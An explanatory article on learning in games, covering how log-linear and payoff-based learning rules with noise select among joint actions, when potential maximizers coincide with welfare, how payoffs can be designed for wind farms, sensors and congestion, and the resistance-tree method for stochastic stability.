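# Log-linear and interdependent learning in games: how noisy learning rules reach efficient outcomes

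## What are the game, the learning rule and the long-run outcome?

Learning in games is a branch of game theory that studies agents who play the same game many times and change what they do in response to what happened before. The agents may be people, firms or machines. Many of the learning rules are very simple and include some randomness, so an agent occasionally does something other than what has worked best so far. This noise can help a group leave a poor arrangement that no single agent would leave on its own. The question is when such rules lead a group to the joint behaviour with the highest total payoff. The two most important families of rules are log-linear learning and payoff-based learning. In log-linear learning, an agent compares the payoffs its actions would give and picks the better ones with exponentially higher probability. In payoff-based learning, an agent reacts only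 to the payoffs it has received.

Wind farms are a standard example. Each turbine has a control setting, the axial induction factor, which determines how much power it extracts from the wind. Extracting power leaves a wake of slower air behind the turbine, so each turbine's power depends on its own setting and on the settings upstream, as *Zeroth-Order Feedback Optimization for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains. Conventional control maximizes the power of each turbine separately. Deljouyi (2020), in *Wind farm power output optimization using cooperative control methods*, points out that this doesn't maximize the power of the whole farm because of the wakes. Turning down a turbine in the front row can reduce its own power slightly while increasing the power of the turbines behind it by more.

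According to Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, a turbine's controller has no access to the settings of the other turbines, because there is no suitable communication system. It also has no formula linking those settings to total power, because engineers understand the aerodynamics poorly. It can only measure its own turbine's output. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, describe the problem in much the same terms. Without a model, nobody can calculate the best settings in advance, so the turbines have to find them by trial and error.

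### The game

A finite game has n agents. Each agent i has a finite set of actions and a payoff function Uᵢ, which assigns a number to every joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), a list of one action for each agent. (Many authors say "utility" for payoff and "action profile" for joint action.) In the wind farm, an action is a setting and a payoff is the power of one turbine. Real settings can take any value between 0 and 1, so a finite game has to restrict them to a short list. Even then, the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of turbines. Ten turbines with five settings each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million.

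The welfare of a joint action is the sum of all payoffs:

W(a) = U₁(a) + U₂(a) + … + Uₙ(a).

For the wind farm, W(a) is total power. A joint action that maximizes W is efficient, or welfare-optimal. Adding up payoffs assumes that one unit means the same for every agent, which is harmless when payoffs are measured in watts but much less so when the agents are people. Pradelski and Young (2010) acknowledge in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* that their learning rule implicitly makes such comparisons between agents.

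A pure Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. An efficient joint action is not always a Nash equilibrium. Shah and Marden use the following version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
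| Agent 1 plays B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Welfare is 1.0 at (A, A), 0.8 when the agents choose different actions and 0.4 at (B, B), so (A, A) is efficient. But (A, A) is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by moving alone to B. At (B, B), an agent that moves alone drops from 0.2 to 0, which makes (B, B) the only pure Nash equilibrium. A learning rule that reliably finds equilibria would therefore lead these two agents to the outcome with the lowest welfare.

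Other games have several equilibria, and those can differ in welfare too. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the two agents receive 5 and 2 at (A, A), 1 and 4 at (B, B), −1 and −2 at (A, B), and −5 and −4 at (B, A). Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, with welfare 7 and 5. Agent 2 receives more at (B, B), where the total is lower, so the agents would disagree about which equilibrium to aim for.

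Both of these are potential games. In a potential game, a single function Φ of the joint action tracks everybody's incentives: whenever one agent moves alone, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Written out, with a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except i,

Uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

A joint action with the highest Φ is always a pure Nash equilibrium, because if an agent could gain by moving alone, that move would raise Φ. Whether it is also efficient depends on the game. In the example of Maddux and colleagues, Φ is 4 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B), 0 at (A, B) and −6 at (B, A), and (A, A) also has the highest welfare. For the prisoner's dilemma above, one can set Φ to 0 at (A, A), 0.3 at the mixed cells and 0.5 at (B, B). These values satisfy the potential condition for every solo move, and they rank the joint actions in the opposite order to welfare.

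Here, "efficient" always means having the highest W. In the original papers, Maddux and colleagues use the word for a maximizer of Φ, while Pradelski and Young call an equilibrium efficient if no other equilibrium would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

### The learning rule

A learning rule maps an agent's experience so far to a probability for each of its actions in the next round. The agent need not forecast what the others will do. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, separates rules in which an agent models its opponent and responds to that model from rules in which it only adjusts to past experience by some heuristic.

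Rules also differ in how much information they demand, and this difference decides where anyone can use them. At the demanding end, an agent knows its own payoff function and observes what everybody else did:

pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(a(0), …, a(t−1); Uᵢ),

where pᵢ(t) is the list of agent i's action probabilities in round t. The term for such rules is "uncoupled", from Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, because one agent's behaviour does not depend on the payoff functions of the others.

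An agent does not need to know who did what if it knows the payoff each of its own actions would have earned, given what the others were doing. Log-linear learning uses these payoffs. Even this smaller requirement is too much for a turbine, because its controller would need to know the power output at settings it did not use.

Least demanding is a rule that uses only the agent's own past actions and the payoffs it received for them:

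pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(aᵢ(0), Uᵢ(a(0)), …, aᵢ(t−1), Uᵢ(a(t−1))).

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, called such rules "radically uncoupled"; they are now usually called completely uncoupled or payoff-based. An agent using one may not know that other agents exist. Pradelski and Young give the example of a commuter who usually takes the same route to work, occasionally tries another, and starts searching seriously for alternatives if the usual trip gets slower over several days. The commuter needs to know only the travel times of trips actually made. An agent that sees only realized payoffs has much less information than one that knows what each of its actions would earn. If its payoff drops while its own action stays the same, it can infer that someone else changed their action, but not who. If it was trying something new when its payoff dropped, it cannot even tell whether its own change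 was the cause.

### The long-run outcome

If every agent's rule has limited memory, play is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The state must include all the past information the rules use. For log-linear learning, the latest joint action is enough. For rules that use the last s rounds, the state is the last s joint actions, so two agents with two actions each and a memory of three rounds have 4³ = 64 states. Some rules also store private variables. In the rule of Marden and colleagues, each agent has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a "mood", which is either content or discontent, and the number of states is still finite.

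The long-run behaviour of a Markov chain is described by its stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over states that one more round leaves unchanged. Without noise, the chain may have many stationary distributions. In the game with equilibria worth 7 and 5, suppose one agent at a time, drawn at random, switches to its best reply. Once play reaches (A, A) or (B, B), it stays there. From (A, B), play moves to (B, B) if agent 1 is drawn first and to (A, A) if agent 2 is. A recurrence class is a set of states that the noise-free process never leaves once inside, and within which it can get from every state to every other. Each of the two equilibria is a recurrence class by itself.

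If the agent that moves chooses every action with at least some small probability, play can eventually reach any joint action from any other, so no state is permanent any more. A finite Markov chain with this property has exactly one stationary distribution. If the chain also has some chance of staying where it is, it cannot be periodic, and the distribution of play approaches the stationary one from any starting point.

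A chain with just two states, X and Y, is enough to see what happens as the noise gets small. In each round, a chain in X moves to Y with probability ε, and a chain in Y moves to X with probability ε². In the long run the flow out of X has to equal the flow back in, or the shares would keep changing. With μ for the stationary distribution,

μ(X) · ε = μ(Y) · ε².

The two shares add up to 1, which gives

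μ(X) = ε / (1 + ε) and μ(Y) = 1 / (1 + ε).

The chain spends about 91% of its time in Y at ε = 0.1 and about 99% at ε = 0.01, and this share goes to 1 as ε goes to zero. When ε is exactly zero, the chain never moves, so any split between X and Y is stationary. Letting the noise shrink to zero selects one of these many stationary distributions.

A state z is stochastically stable if its stationary share μ(z) has a positive limit as ε goes to zero. In the example, only Y is stochastically stable. Which states are stable depends on the powers of ε, not on constant factors. Replacing ε by 5ε in the move from X to Y changes the shares at any given noise level but not the limit. If the two switching probabilities were ε and 3ε, the shares would be 3/4 and 1/4 at every noise level, so both states would be stochastically stable. Larger chains need more bookkeeping, but the comparison between any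 two states has the same form. *Population Games* (Blume 1995) shows that the ratio of their shares, μ(Y)/μ(X), equals the probability of getting from X to Y before returning to X, divided by the probability of getting from Y to X before returning to Y.

A rule "reaches" a joint action here in the sense that players play it most of the time, though they keep leaving it. At ε = 0.01, the chain leaves Y about once every 10,000 rounds, spends around 100 rounds in X and comes back, and this cycle repeats forever. Pradelski and Young say explicitly that their rule does not converge, and that it "selects" an equilibrium only in the sense that play is there in a high proportion of all periods. They cite a proof by Yakov Babichenko that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can do better than this across games in general. Young's 2007 survey reports a related theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell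 that no uncoupled rule whose state is the last s rounds of play settles with certainty on an equilibrium, or close to one, in every game. Some rules avoid these limits by changing their parameters slowly over time, but for rules with fixed parameters, the realistic goal is to play the desired joint action most of the time.

### Where the ideas come from

The study of lasting noise in games began with ideas from biology. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, argued that the evolutionarily stable strategy, a standard concept in the theory of natural selection, does not capture long-run stability in a system exposed to random shocks, and defined a notion that does. Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* then placed the noise in individual choices. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied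 a finite population in which successful strategies spread and mutations can occur in every period. They found that the mutations drastically reduce the number of equilibria that last. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied agents who respond to partial information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, typically one equilibrium of a coordination game prevails almost all of the time. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, introduced the log-linear form of choice, under which an agent is less likely to make an error the more it would reduce the agent's payoff.

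These economists wanted to explain which convention a population ends up with, and their models did not select for efficiency. According to Blume's 1995 survey, the sharpest early results concerned two-by-two coordination games, where the stochastically stable outcome was the risk-dominant equilibrium. Roughly, this is the equilibrium whose action is safer for an agent who has no idea what the other agent will do. It can yield lower welfare than the alternative equilibrium.

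In the 2000s, engineers working on distributed control began using the same tools to design systems. Pradelski and Young note that the rule then no longer has to describe real behaviour accurately, since a designer can build it into the agents. The designer can also choose a rule for the outcome it produces. Much of the early engineering work relied on potential games. The wind farm is hard to set up as a potential game because designing suitable payoffs would require aerodynamic knowledge that engineers lack. Marden and colleagues developed their payoff-based rule with this case in mind.

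## Does log-linear learning favour the best joint action?

When agents use log-linear learning in a potential game, an exact formula gives the share of time they spend at each joint action. They spend most of their time at joint actions with a high potential Φ. This works well if the joint action with the highest potential also has the highest welfare. Often it doesn't, and the agents can then spend nearly all their time at a joint action that is worse for all of them than another.

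### The rule

Each round has three steps:

1. One agent gets the chance to revise its action. All n agents are equally likely to get it.
2. Everyone else repeats their last action.
3. The revising agent i works out what each of its actions would earn against the others' current actions a₋ᵢ, and picks action aᵢ with probability

pᵢ(aᵢ) = exp(β Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Zᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where Zᵢ(a₋ᵢ) is the sum of exp(β Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) over all of agent i's actions a′ᵢ, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

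At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at large β it nearly always picks a best reply. Only differences between payoffs matter, because the odds of one action against another are exp(β × the payoff difference). Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) point out in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* that adding a constant to an agent's payoffs changes nothing, while multiplying everybody's payoffs by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. So a value of β means little without the unit of payoff. If a wind farm switched from megawatts to kilowatts, it would have to divide β by 1,000 to keep the same behaviour.

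Here is a game in which two agents want to coordinate:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are pure Nash equilibria. Welfare is 8 at (A, A), 10 at (B, B) and 4 when the agents choose different actions. Both agents do better at (B, B) than at (A, A), so they have no conflict over which equilibrium to aim for.

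Suppose β = 1 and the agents are at (B, B). The revising agent compares 5 for staying with 3 for switching, and switches with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 12%. At (A, A) it compares 4 with 1, and switches with probability 1/(1 + e³), about 5%. At β = 5, an agent leaves (B, B) about once in 22,000 rounds and (A, A) about once in 3.3 million. The agents earn more at (B, B), but they leave it more often because switching loses the revising agent only 2 there, compared with 3 at (A, A).

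### The stationary distribution

This is a potential game, with Φ equal to 3 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 at the two mismatches. To find the long-run shares in any potential game, take two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in what agent i does. The probability of moving from a to a′ in one round is

P(a → a′) = (1/n) · exp(β Uᵢ(a′)) / Zᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

The move back has the same form with Uᵢ(a) on top. The factor 1/n and the sum Zᵢ are the same in both directions, because Zᵢ depends only on the other agents, who haven't moved. Dividing one probability by the other leaves

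P(a → a′) / P(a′ → a) = exp(β [Uᵢ(a′) − Uᵢ(a)]) = exp(β [Φ(a′) − Φ(a)]).

The second equality is the definition of a potential game. Now try the distribution

μ(a) = exp(β Φ(a)) / Σ_b exp(β Φ(b)),

where the sum runs over all joint actions b. With these shares,

μ(a) P(a → a′) = μ(a′) P(a′ → a).

This condition, called detailed balance, means that the long-run flow from a to a′ equals the flow back. If the joint actions differ in more than one agent's action, both flows are zero, since only one agent moves per round. When every pair balances, the total flow into each joint action equals the total flow out, so μ is stationary. It is the only stationary distribution because every action always has a positive probability of being chosen.

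Blume brought this result into game theory from statistical physics, where μ is called the Gibbs distribution and 1/β corresponds to temperature. Jaleel and Shamma (2018), in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, analyse another rule, "Metropolis learning", in which the revising agent considers one randomly picked alternative. The agent switches for certain if the alternative's payoff is at least as high as its current one, and otherwise with probability exp(−β × the loss). The ratio of forward to backward probabilities is the same as in log-linear learning, so the long-run shares are the same too, although the agent compares only two payoffs per revision.

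As β grows, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the maximizers of Φ. Let a\* be one of them. For any other joint action a,

μ(a) / μ(a\*) = exp(−β [Φ(a\*) − Φ(a)]),

which goes to zero if Φ(a) is below the maximum. The stochastically stable states are therefore exactly the maximizers of Φ, and if there are several, they get equal shares.

The formula also gives a β large enough to keep the agents at a maximizer most of the time. If M joint actions fall short of the maximum, each by at least some gap, their combined share of the time is at most M · exp(−β × gap). Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions, so β × gap = 20.7 is enough to keep the agents at a maximizer at least 99% of the time. Maddux and colleagues choose β by a similar calculation. A larger β slows the process, however, as a later section discusses.

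These results don't automatically hold in games without a potential. In Matching Pennies, one agent wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Auletta and colleagues show that agents using log-linear learning play each of the four joint actions a quarter of the time, whatever β is.

In the coordination game, the Gibbs distribution gives these shares:

| β | (A, A) | (B, B) | Mismatches | Average welfare |
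|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 6.50 |
| 1 | 68.1% | 25.1% | 6.8% | 8.23 |
| 2 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.4% | 8.22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 8.01 |

So the agents end up at the worse equilibrium. As β rises, average welfare peaks at about 8.29 near β = 1.35 and then falls back towards 8, because reducing noise at first mainly reduces mismatches but later mainly reduces the time spent at (B, B). Auletta and colleagues prove for coordination games like this one that, with β large enough, average welfare is at least that of the worse equilibrium. That guarantee is of little use in this game, because the agents approach the worse equilibrium as β grows.

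The stag hunt, a standard model of risky cooperation, is another example. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, computed the exact share of time the hunters spend on each outcome. At β = 0.5, they hunt stag together 26% of the time and hare together 43% of the time. At β = 2, the shares are 12% and 85%, and at β = 10 they hunt hare together 99.995% of the time. Garrido-Merchán adds that more data or a better learning rate won't close this gap, because it isn't a failure of optimization.

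In both games the potential maximizer is the risk-dominant equilibrium. A player whose partner is equally likely to play A or B earns 3.5 on average from playing A and 3 from playing B.

### Why potential and welfare come apart

Take the difference between an agent's payoff and the potential, Uᵢ − Φ. When agent i moves alone, both terms change by the same amount, so the difference stays fixed. It can therefore depend only on what the others do:

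Uᵢ(a) = Φ(a) + gᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

The term gᵢ is a benefit or harm that the others cause agent i regardless of what i does. Adding up over all agents gives

W(a) = n Φ(a) + g₁(a₋₁) + … + gₙ(a₋ₙ).

In the coordination game, each agent has g = 1 when the other plays A and g = 3 when the other plays B. This gives 2 × 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 at (A, A), 2 × 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 at (B, B), and 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 at a mismatch. These totals match the payoff table. An agent that plays B instead of A raises the other's g by 2, but its own payoff doesn't include that benefit.

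Log-linear learning cannot respond to this favour, because the factor exp(β gᵢ) multiplies both the weight of each of agent i's actions and the sum of those weights, Zᵢ, so it cancels. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that any finite game splits into three parts: a potential part, a part that contains the cycles of conflicting interests, and a "nonstrategic" part, in which an agent's own action doesn't affect its payoff. Changing the nonstrategic part doesn't change the equilibria, but it can completely change which of them are efficient.

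The loss therefore has no general bound. Suppose each agent in the coordination game gets an extra 95 whenever the other plays B. Each agent then gets 100 at (B, B) and still gets 4 at (A, A), while at a mismatch the agent playing A gets 98 and the other gets 1. The extra payoff doesn't change how much an agent gains or loses by switching actions, so the agents still spend 99.3% of their time at (A, A) when β = 5. Welfare there is 8, compared with 99 at a mismatch and 200 at (B, B).

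The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section has the same structure, with g equal to 0.5 if the other agent plays A and −0.3 if it plays B. An agent that plays A rather than B therefore raises the other agent's payoff by 0.8. At β = 10, log-linear learning spends about 78% of its time at (B, B), where welfare is lowest, and about 0.5% at (A, A), where it is highest.

The literature also uses "efficient" for any maximizer of Φ, which can mislead here because it would make (A, A) efficient in the coordination game, although both agents would prefer (B, B). Maddux and colleagues justify this usage for games in which potential and welfare are aligned, but their convergence theorem covers all potential games. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) states the guarantee more safely, in terms of the percentage of time spent at a potential maximizer. This guarantee implies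 efficiency if every maximizer of Φ also maximizes W, even if Φ and W are not equal.

### How large the loss is in practice-like games

Games with more structure do have bounds on the loss. In a load balancing game, each agent owns a job and puts it on one of m identical machines. Its cost is the total load on its machine. Researchers usually judge the outcome by the makespan, the load on the fullest machine, so the loss here is measured in makespan rather than summed payoffs. The potential is the sum of the squared loads, and a move that lowers an agent's cost also lowers the potential.

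Suppose two machines must process jobs of size 2, 2, 1 and 1. If both large jobs share a machine, the loads are 4 and 2. This is a pure Nash equilibrium, since a large job that moved would still face a load of 4. The best arrangement has loads of 3 and 3, so the maximum load in the equilibrium is 4/3 times the optimum. On m machines, the worst equilibrium can reach 2(1 − 1/(m+1)) times the optimum, which approaches 2 as m grows. In the two-machine example, however, the sum of squared loads is 20 in the bad equilibrium and 18 in the balanced arrangement, so minimizing the potential rules out the bad equilibrium.

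Potential minimizers can still miss the optimum. In *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria in Load Balancing Games*, Mamageishvili and Penna (2015) credit Asadpour and Saberi with introducing the question of how bad they can be and placing the worst case between 19/18 and 3/2 of the optimum. Mamageishvili and Penna narrowed this to between 7/6 and 4/3. The smallest of their family of examples has three machines and, with all sizes doubled, jobs of 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 9. The loads can be 9, 12 and 12, which is optimal, or 13, 10 and 10. Both arrangements have the lowest possible sum of squares, 369, so the potential doesn't separate them. The ratio is 13/12 in this example and approaches 7/6 in larger examples of this type.

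These figures do not necessarily apply to log-linear learning, because this is only a weighted potential game. When a job of size w moves, the sum of squares changes by 2w times the change in the job's cost. The Gibbs formula holds exactly if each job multiplies its cost by its size before choosing, but not in general if all jobs use their unweighted costs with the same β.

Log-linear learning also tends to favour good joint actions in congestion games, in which agents share resources that get more costly with use. *Rosenthal's potential*, the standard potential for these games, adds up the cost that each successive user of a resource would face. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) describes the minimizers of this potential as usually good approximations of the joint action with the lowest total cost. Auletta and colleagues study a three-agent game with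 one equilibrium that costs the agents 6 in total and another that costs 15. The second costs 2.5 times the optimum, the worst possible ratio for an equilibrium in congestion games with linear costs and at least three agents. Random play costs 13.5 on average. Under log-linear learning, the average falls towards 6 as β grows, because the equilibrium with the lower total cost also has the lower potential.

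### Choosing payoffs so that potential equals welfare

If the agents are machines, a designer can choose their payoffs. From here on, W is the designer's objective, whatever payoffs the agents use in the rule. The aim is to choose those payoffs so that Φ = W.

**Common payoffs.** The simplest choice is to give every agent the whole welfare, Uᵢ = W, so that when one agent changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as W. Suppose both agents in the coordination game receive 8 at (A, A), 10 at (B, B) and 4 at the other two joint actions. Under log-linear learning, they spend 88% of their time at (B, B) at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 5. (A, A) is still an equilibrium, since an agent that moves alone from it lowers its payoff from 8 to 4, but noise is more likely to move the agents from (A, A) to (B, B) than back. The drawback is that, to revise its action, an agent must know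 what the welfare of the entire system would be under each of its options.

**Marginal contributions.** A less demanding choice pays each agent what its presence adds:

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(a without agent i).

The second term doesn't depend on agent i's action, so it is another gᵢ and cancels when i compares its actions, which again gives Φ = W. The advantage is that i doesn't need to know the parts of W it cannot affect, because they drop out of the subtraction.

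Coverage problems are a good place to see this at work. Two sensors can each watch spot x, worth 10, or spot y, worth 4. Watching a spot twice adds nothing. The best joint action is to split up, for a welfare of 14. Compare marginal contributions with equal shares, under which sensors at the same spot divide its value:

| Joint action | Welfare | Equal-share payoffs | Φ, equal shares | Marginal payoffs | Φ, marginal |
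|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at x | 10 | 5, 5 | 15 | 0, 0 | 10 |
| One at each | 14 | 10, 4 | 14 | 10, 4 | 14 |
| Both at y | 4 | 2, 2 | 6 | 0, 0 | 4 |

When sensors at the same spot share its value equally, the sensor at y would get more from half of x than from all of y, so at β = 5 both sensors are at x about 99% of the time. When each sensor's payoff is its marginal contribution, a second sensor at x gets nothing, so it moves away. The sensors are then at different spots 99% of the time, even at β = 1. Computing a sensor's payoff requires only the values of the spots it could watch and whether the other sensor is there.

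**Congestion charges.** Drivers have their own costs, which a designer can't replace but can add to. Suppose a road costs each driver c(k) when k drivers use it. The kth driver raises the cost of the other k − 1, so let the charge be that harm:

t(k) = (k − 1) · [c(k) − c(k − 1)].

A driver's cost including the charge is then k·c(k) − (k − 1)·c(k − 1). Rosenthal's potential adds these up from the first user to the last, and everything cancels except k·c(k), the total travel cost on the road. With the charge in place, minimizing the potential means minimizing total travel cost. (The charges themselves don't count as a loss, because someone else receives the money.)

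For instance, suppose two drivers each choose between a narrow road, which takes 2 hours for a lone driver and 4 hours each for two drivers, and a long road, which always takes 5 hours. Both take the narrow road, for a total of 8 hours, although splitting up would take 7. If each driver is charged the equivalent of 2 hours for sharing the narrow road, sharing it becomes as bad as a 6-hour trip, so one of them takes the long road. Whoever sets the charge has to know how many drivers use each road and how travel time rises with traffic. A driver needs to know only the travel time and charge on each available route. If the charge is in money, somebody also has to decide how much an hour of travel is worth.

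### When the payoffs must add up, or the information is missing

Marginal contributions don't add up to welfare. With both sensors at x, the payoffs sum to 0 although welfare is 10. This is harmless when payoffs are just numbers inside a controller, but firms that divide real revenue need "budget-balanced" payoffs, which sum to exactly the amount being divided. Marden and Wierman, in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, prove that no budget-balanced design can guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium. In the sensor game, for example, equal shares are budget-balanced, but the optimum, where the sensors split up, isn't an equilibrium under them. Marden and Wierman avoid this limit by letting payoffs depend on extra state information as well as on the current actions.

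Gopalakrishnan (2013) showed that, for a broad class of games including coverage and routing, the only payoff rules that guarantee even the existence of an equilibrium are those equivalent to generalized weighted Shapley values. A Shapley value averages an agent's marginal contribution over the orders in which the agents could have arrived.

Most research on utility design judges a payoff design by the value of its worst pure equilibrium as a fraction of the optimum. This measure, the "price of anarchy", makes sense if the agents might stop at any equilibrium, but it can rank designs differently from how they perform under log-linear learning. Suppose sensor 1 can watch x or y, worth 10 each, and sensor 2 can watch x or stay idle. With marginal contributions, sensor 1 at x and sensor 2 idle is an equilibrium worth 10 out of a possible 20, since neither gains by moving alone. Equal shares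 eliminate this equilibrium, because sensor 2 would get half of x by watching it. Log-linear learning leaves it even with marginal contributions, because sensor 1 is indifferent between x and y and soon drifts to y, after which sensor 2 gains by watching x. By contrast, equal shares failed in the earlier game with spots worth 10 and 4.

*Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) designs payoffs for allocation problems with diminishing returns. Under these payoffs, every equilibrium reaches at least 1 − c/e of the optimum, where c is the curvature of the welfare function, a measure of how strongly returns diminish. In coverage problems c is 1, so the guarantee is about 63%. This matches the guarantee of the best centralized algorithms that run in polynomial time. Log-linear learning with marginal-contribution payoffs guarantees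 the full optimum in the long run, but not within polynomial time.

These results assume that agents can see what the others are doing. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) shows that in coverage problems, if even one agent cannot observe one other agent, the best possible guarantee drops from 63% to at most 50%, for any choice of payoffs in the paper's model. Suppose a "blind" sensor, which sees only itself, chooses between spots worth 10 and 9, while a second sensor can watch only the spot worth 10. The blind sensor chooses the spot worth 10, so the total is 10 when it could have been 19. A designer can scale the blind sensor's payoffs up or down, but the sensor always counts only itself at a spot, so its payoff can't depend on whether the other sensor is there. Noise doesn't help either, because as β grows, log-linear learning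 leads the blind sensor to the same spot.

With κ blind agents out of n, the best guarantee is 1/(1 + κ), or 1/n if all are blind. Three blind agents among fifteen therefore reduce it to a quarter. Marginal contributions, computed from whatever each agent can see, achieve this bound. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025) found this numerically in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, and Singh and Brown later proved it. The arrangement of the gaps in observation matters more than their number. If at least one agent in every pair can see the other, marginal contributions still guarantee 50%.

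Coverage is an extreme case because a second agent at a spot adds nothing. When a second agent adds something, the losses are smaller. In numerical tests by Singh and Brown, payoffs designed for full information stayed close to the best possible after some agents could no longer observe the others. If returns increase as agents join the same resource, payoffs that ignore the other agents give the best guarantee for any pattern of observation.

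Missing information can lower the guarantee for log-linear learning, and it can also make the Gibbs formula inapplicable. Singh and Brown note that some combinations of payoffs and observation patterns produce games with no pure Nash equilibrium. Every finite potential game has at least one, so these games lack the potential function that the formula requires.

A turbine has less information than a blind sensor, which is given the value of each spot. The later payoff-based rules are meant for agents like the turbine, and can reach the optimum without designed payoffs.

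## How does the vanishing-noise argument work?

The Gibbs formula depends on detailed balance, which most learning rules don't satisfy. In Matching Pennies, for example, the current loser is much more likely to switch than the current winner under log-linear learning. Play therefore cycles through the four joint actions mostly in one direction, and the flow from one to the next is much larger than the flow back.

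In that game, symmetry still gives the long-run shares. In general, finding them requires solving a system with one linear equation per state. In a survey with the same title as Foster and Young's paper, *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm calls this computationally daunting unless the number of states is small. Payoff-based rules have many states because each agent carries private variables. With the moods and benchmarks that Shah and Marden list for the rule of Marden and colleagues, ten turbines, each with five settings and five possible power levels, have 50¹⁰ joint states, or about 10¹⁷.

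It is much easier to find where the process spends its time as the noise goes to zero. In the two-state chain from the first section, the answer depended only on the powers of ε in the two switching probabilities. The same is true of larger chains, and the powers usually follow directly from the learning rule.

### Resistance

The method starts with the noise-free process and its recurrence classes. For log-linear learning, this process is the limit of infinite β, in which the revising agent always picks a best reply. In the coordination game with payoffs of 4 each at (A, A) and 5 each at (B, B), each of the two equilibria is its own recurrence class. In Matching Pennies, the process keeps cycling through all four joint actions, so they form a single class.

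The noise then has to be a "regular perturbation" of this process. Jaleel and Shamma give three conditions:

1. For small positive ε, the process has a unique long-run distribution and approaches it from any start.
2. As ε goes to zero, every transition probability approaches its noise-free value.
3. For every transition that is possible with noise, there is a number r ≥ 0 such that its probability divided by εʳ approaches a positive, finite limit.

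The number r is the resistance of the transition. A transition that can happen without noise has resistance 0.

For log-linear learning, ε = exp(−β). Suppose the revising agent's best reply earns u\* and another action earns u. Dividing the top and bottom of the choice formula by exp(βu\*) gives

probability of the other action = ε^(u\* − u) / (sum of the same expression over all actions).

As ε goes to zero, the sum approaches the number of best replies, so the resistance is u\* − u, the payoff the agent gives up by not choosing a best reply. Under Metropolis learning, the resistance is the loss compared with the agent's current action. Suppose an agent's three actions would earn 0, 4 and 5, and it is playing the first. Switching to the second has resistance 1 under log-linear learning and 0 under Metropolis learning. The two rules still have the same stochastically stable states in potential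 games.

A path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so its resistance is the sum of their resistances. The process may have many paths from one recurrence class to another, and for small ε the one with the least resistance matters most. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, points out that finding the most probable path is a shortest-path problem if the length of each step is minus the logarithm of its probability. Standard route-finding algorithms can solve it.

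In the coordination game, an agent that leaves (A, A) gets 1 instead of 4, so this step has resistance 3. The agent still playing A would then do better by switching to B. If it revises next, its switch leads to (B, B) and adds no resistance, so the path from (A, A) to (B, B) has resistance 3. In the other direction, the first step has resistance 5 − 3 = 2 and the second again adds none, so the path has resistance 2.

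### Trees and stochastic potential

With more than two recurrence classes, the process can go from one to another through a third, so the argument compares trees of transitions rather than pairs of classes. A rooted tree has one class as its root and one arrow out of each of the other classes, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The tree's resistance is the sum of the least resistances along its arrows, and the stochastic potential of a class is the lowest resistance of any tree rooted there. Young proved in *The Evolution of Conventions* that the stochastically stable states are exactly those in the recurrence classes with the lowest stochastic potential.

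With two classes, each tree has a single arrow. The tree rooted at (A, A) has the arrow from (B, B), with resistance 2, and the tree rooted at (B, B) has the arrow from (A, A), with resistance 3. So (A, A) is stochastically stable. The two stochastic potentials differ by 1, so the long-run share of (B, B) is of order ε times that of (A, A). In the Gibbs distribution, the ratio is exactly ε.

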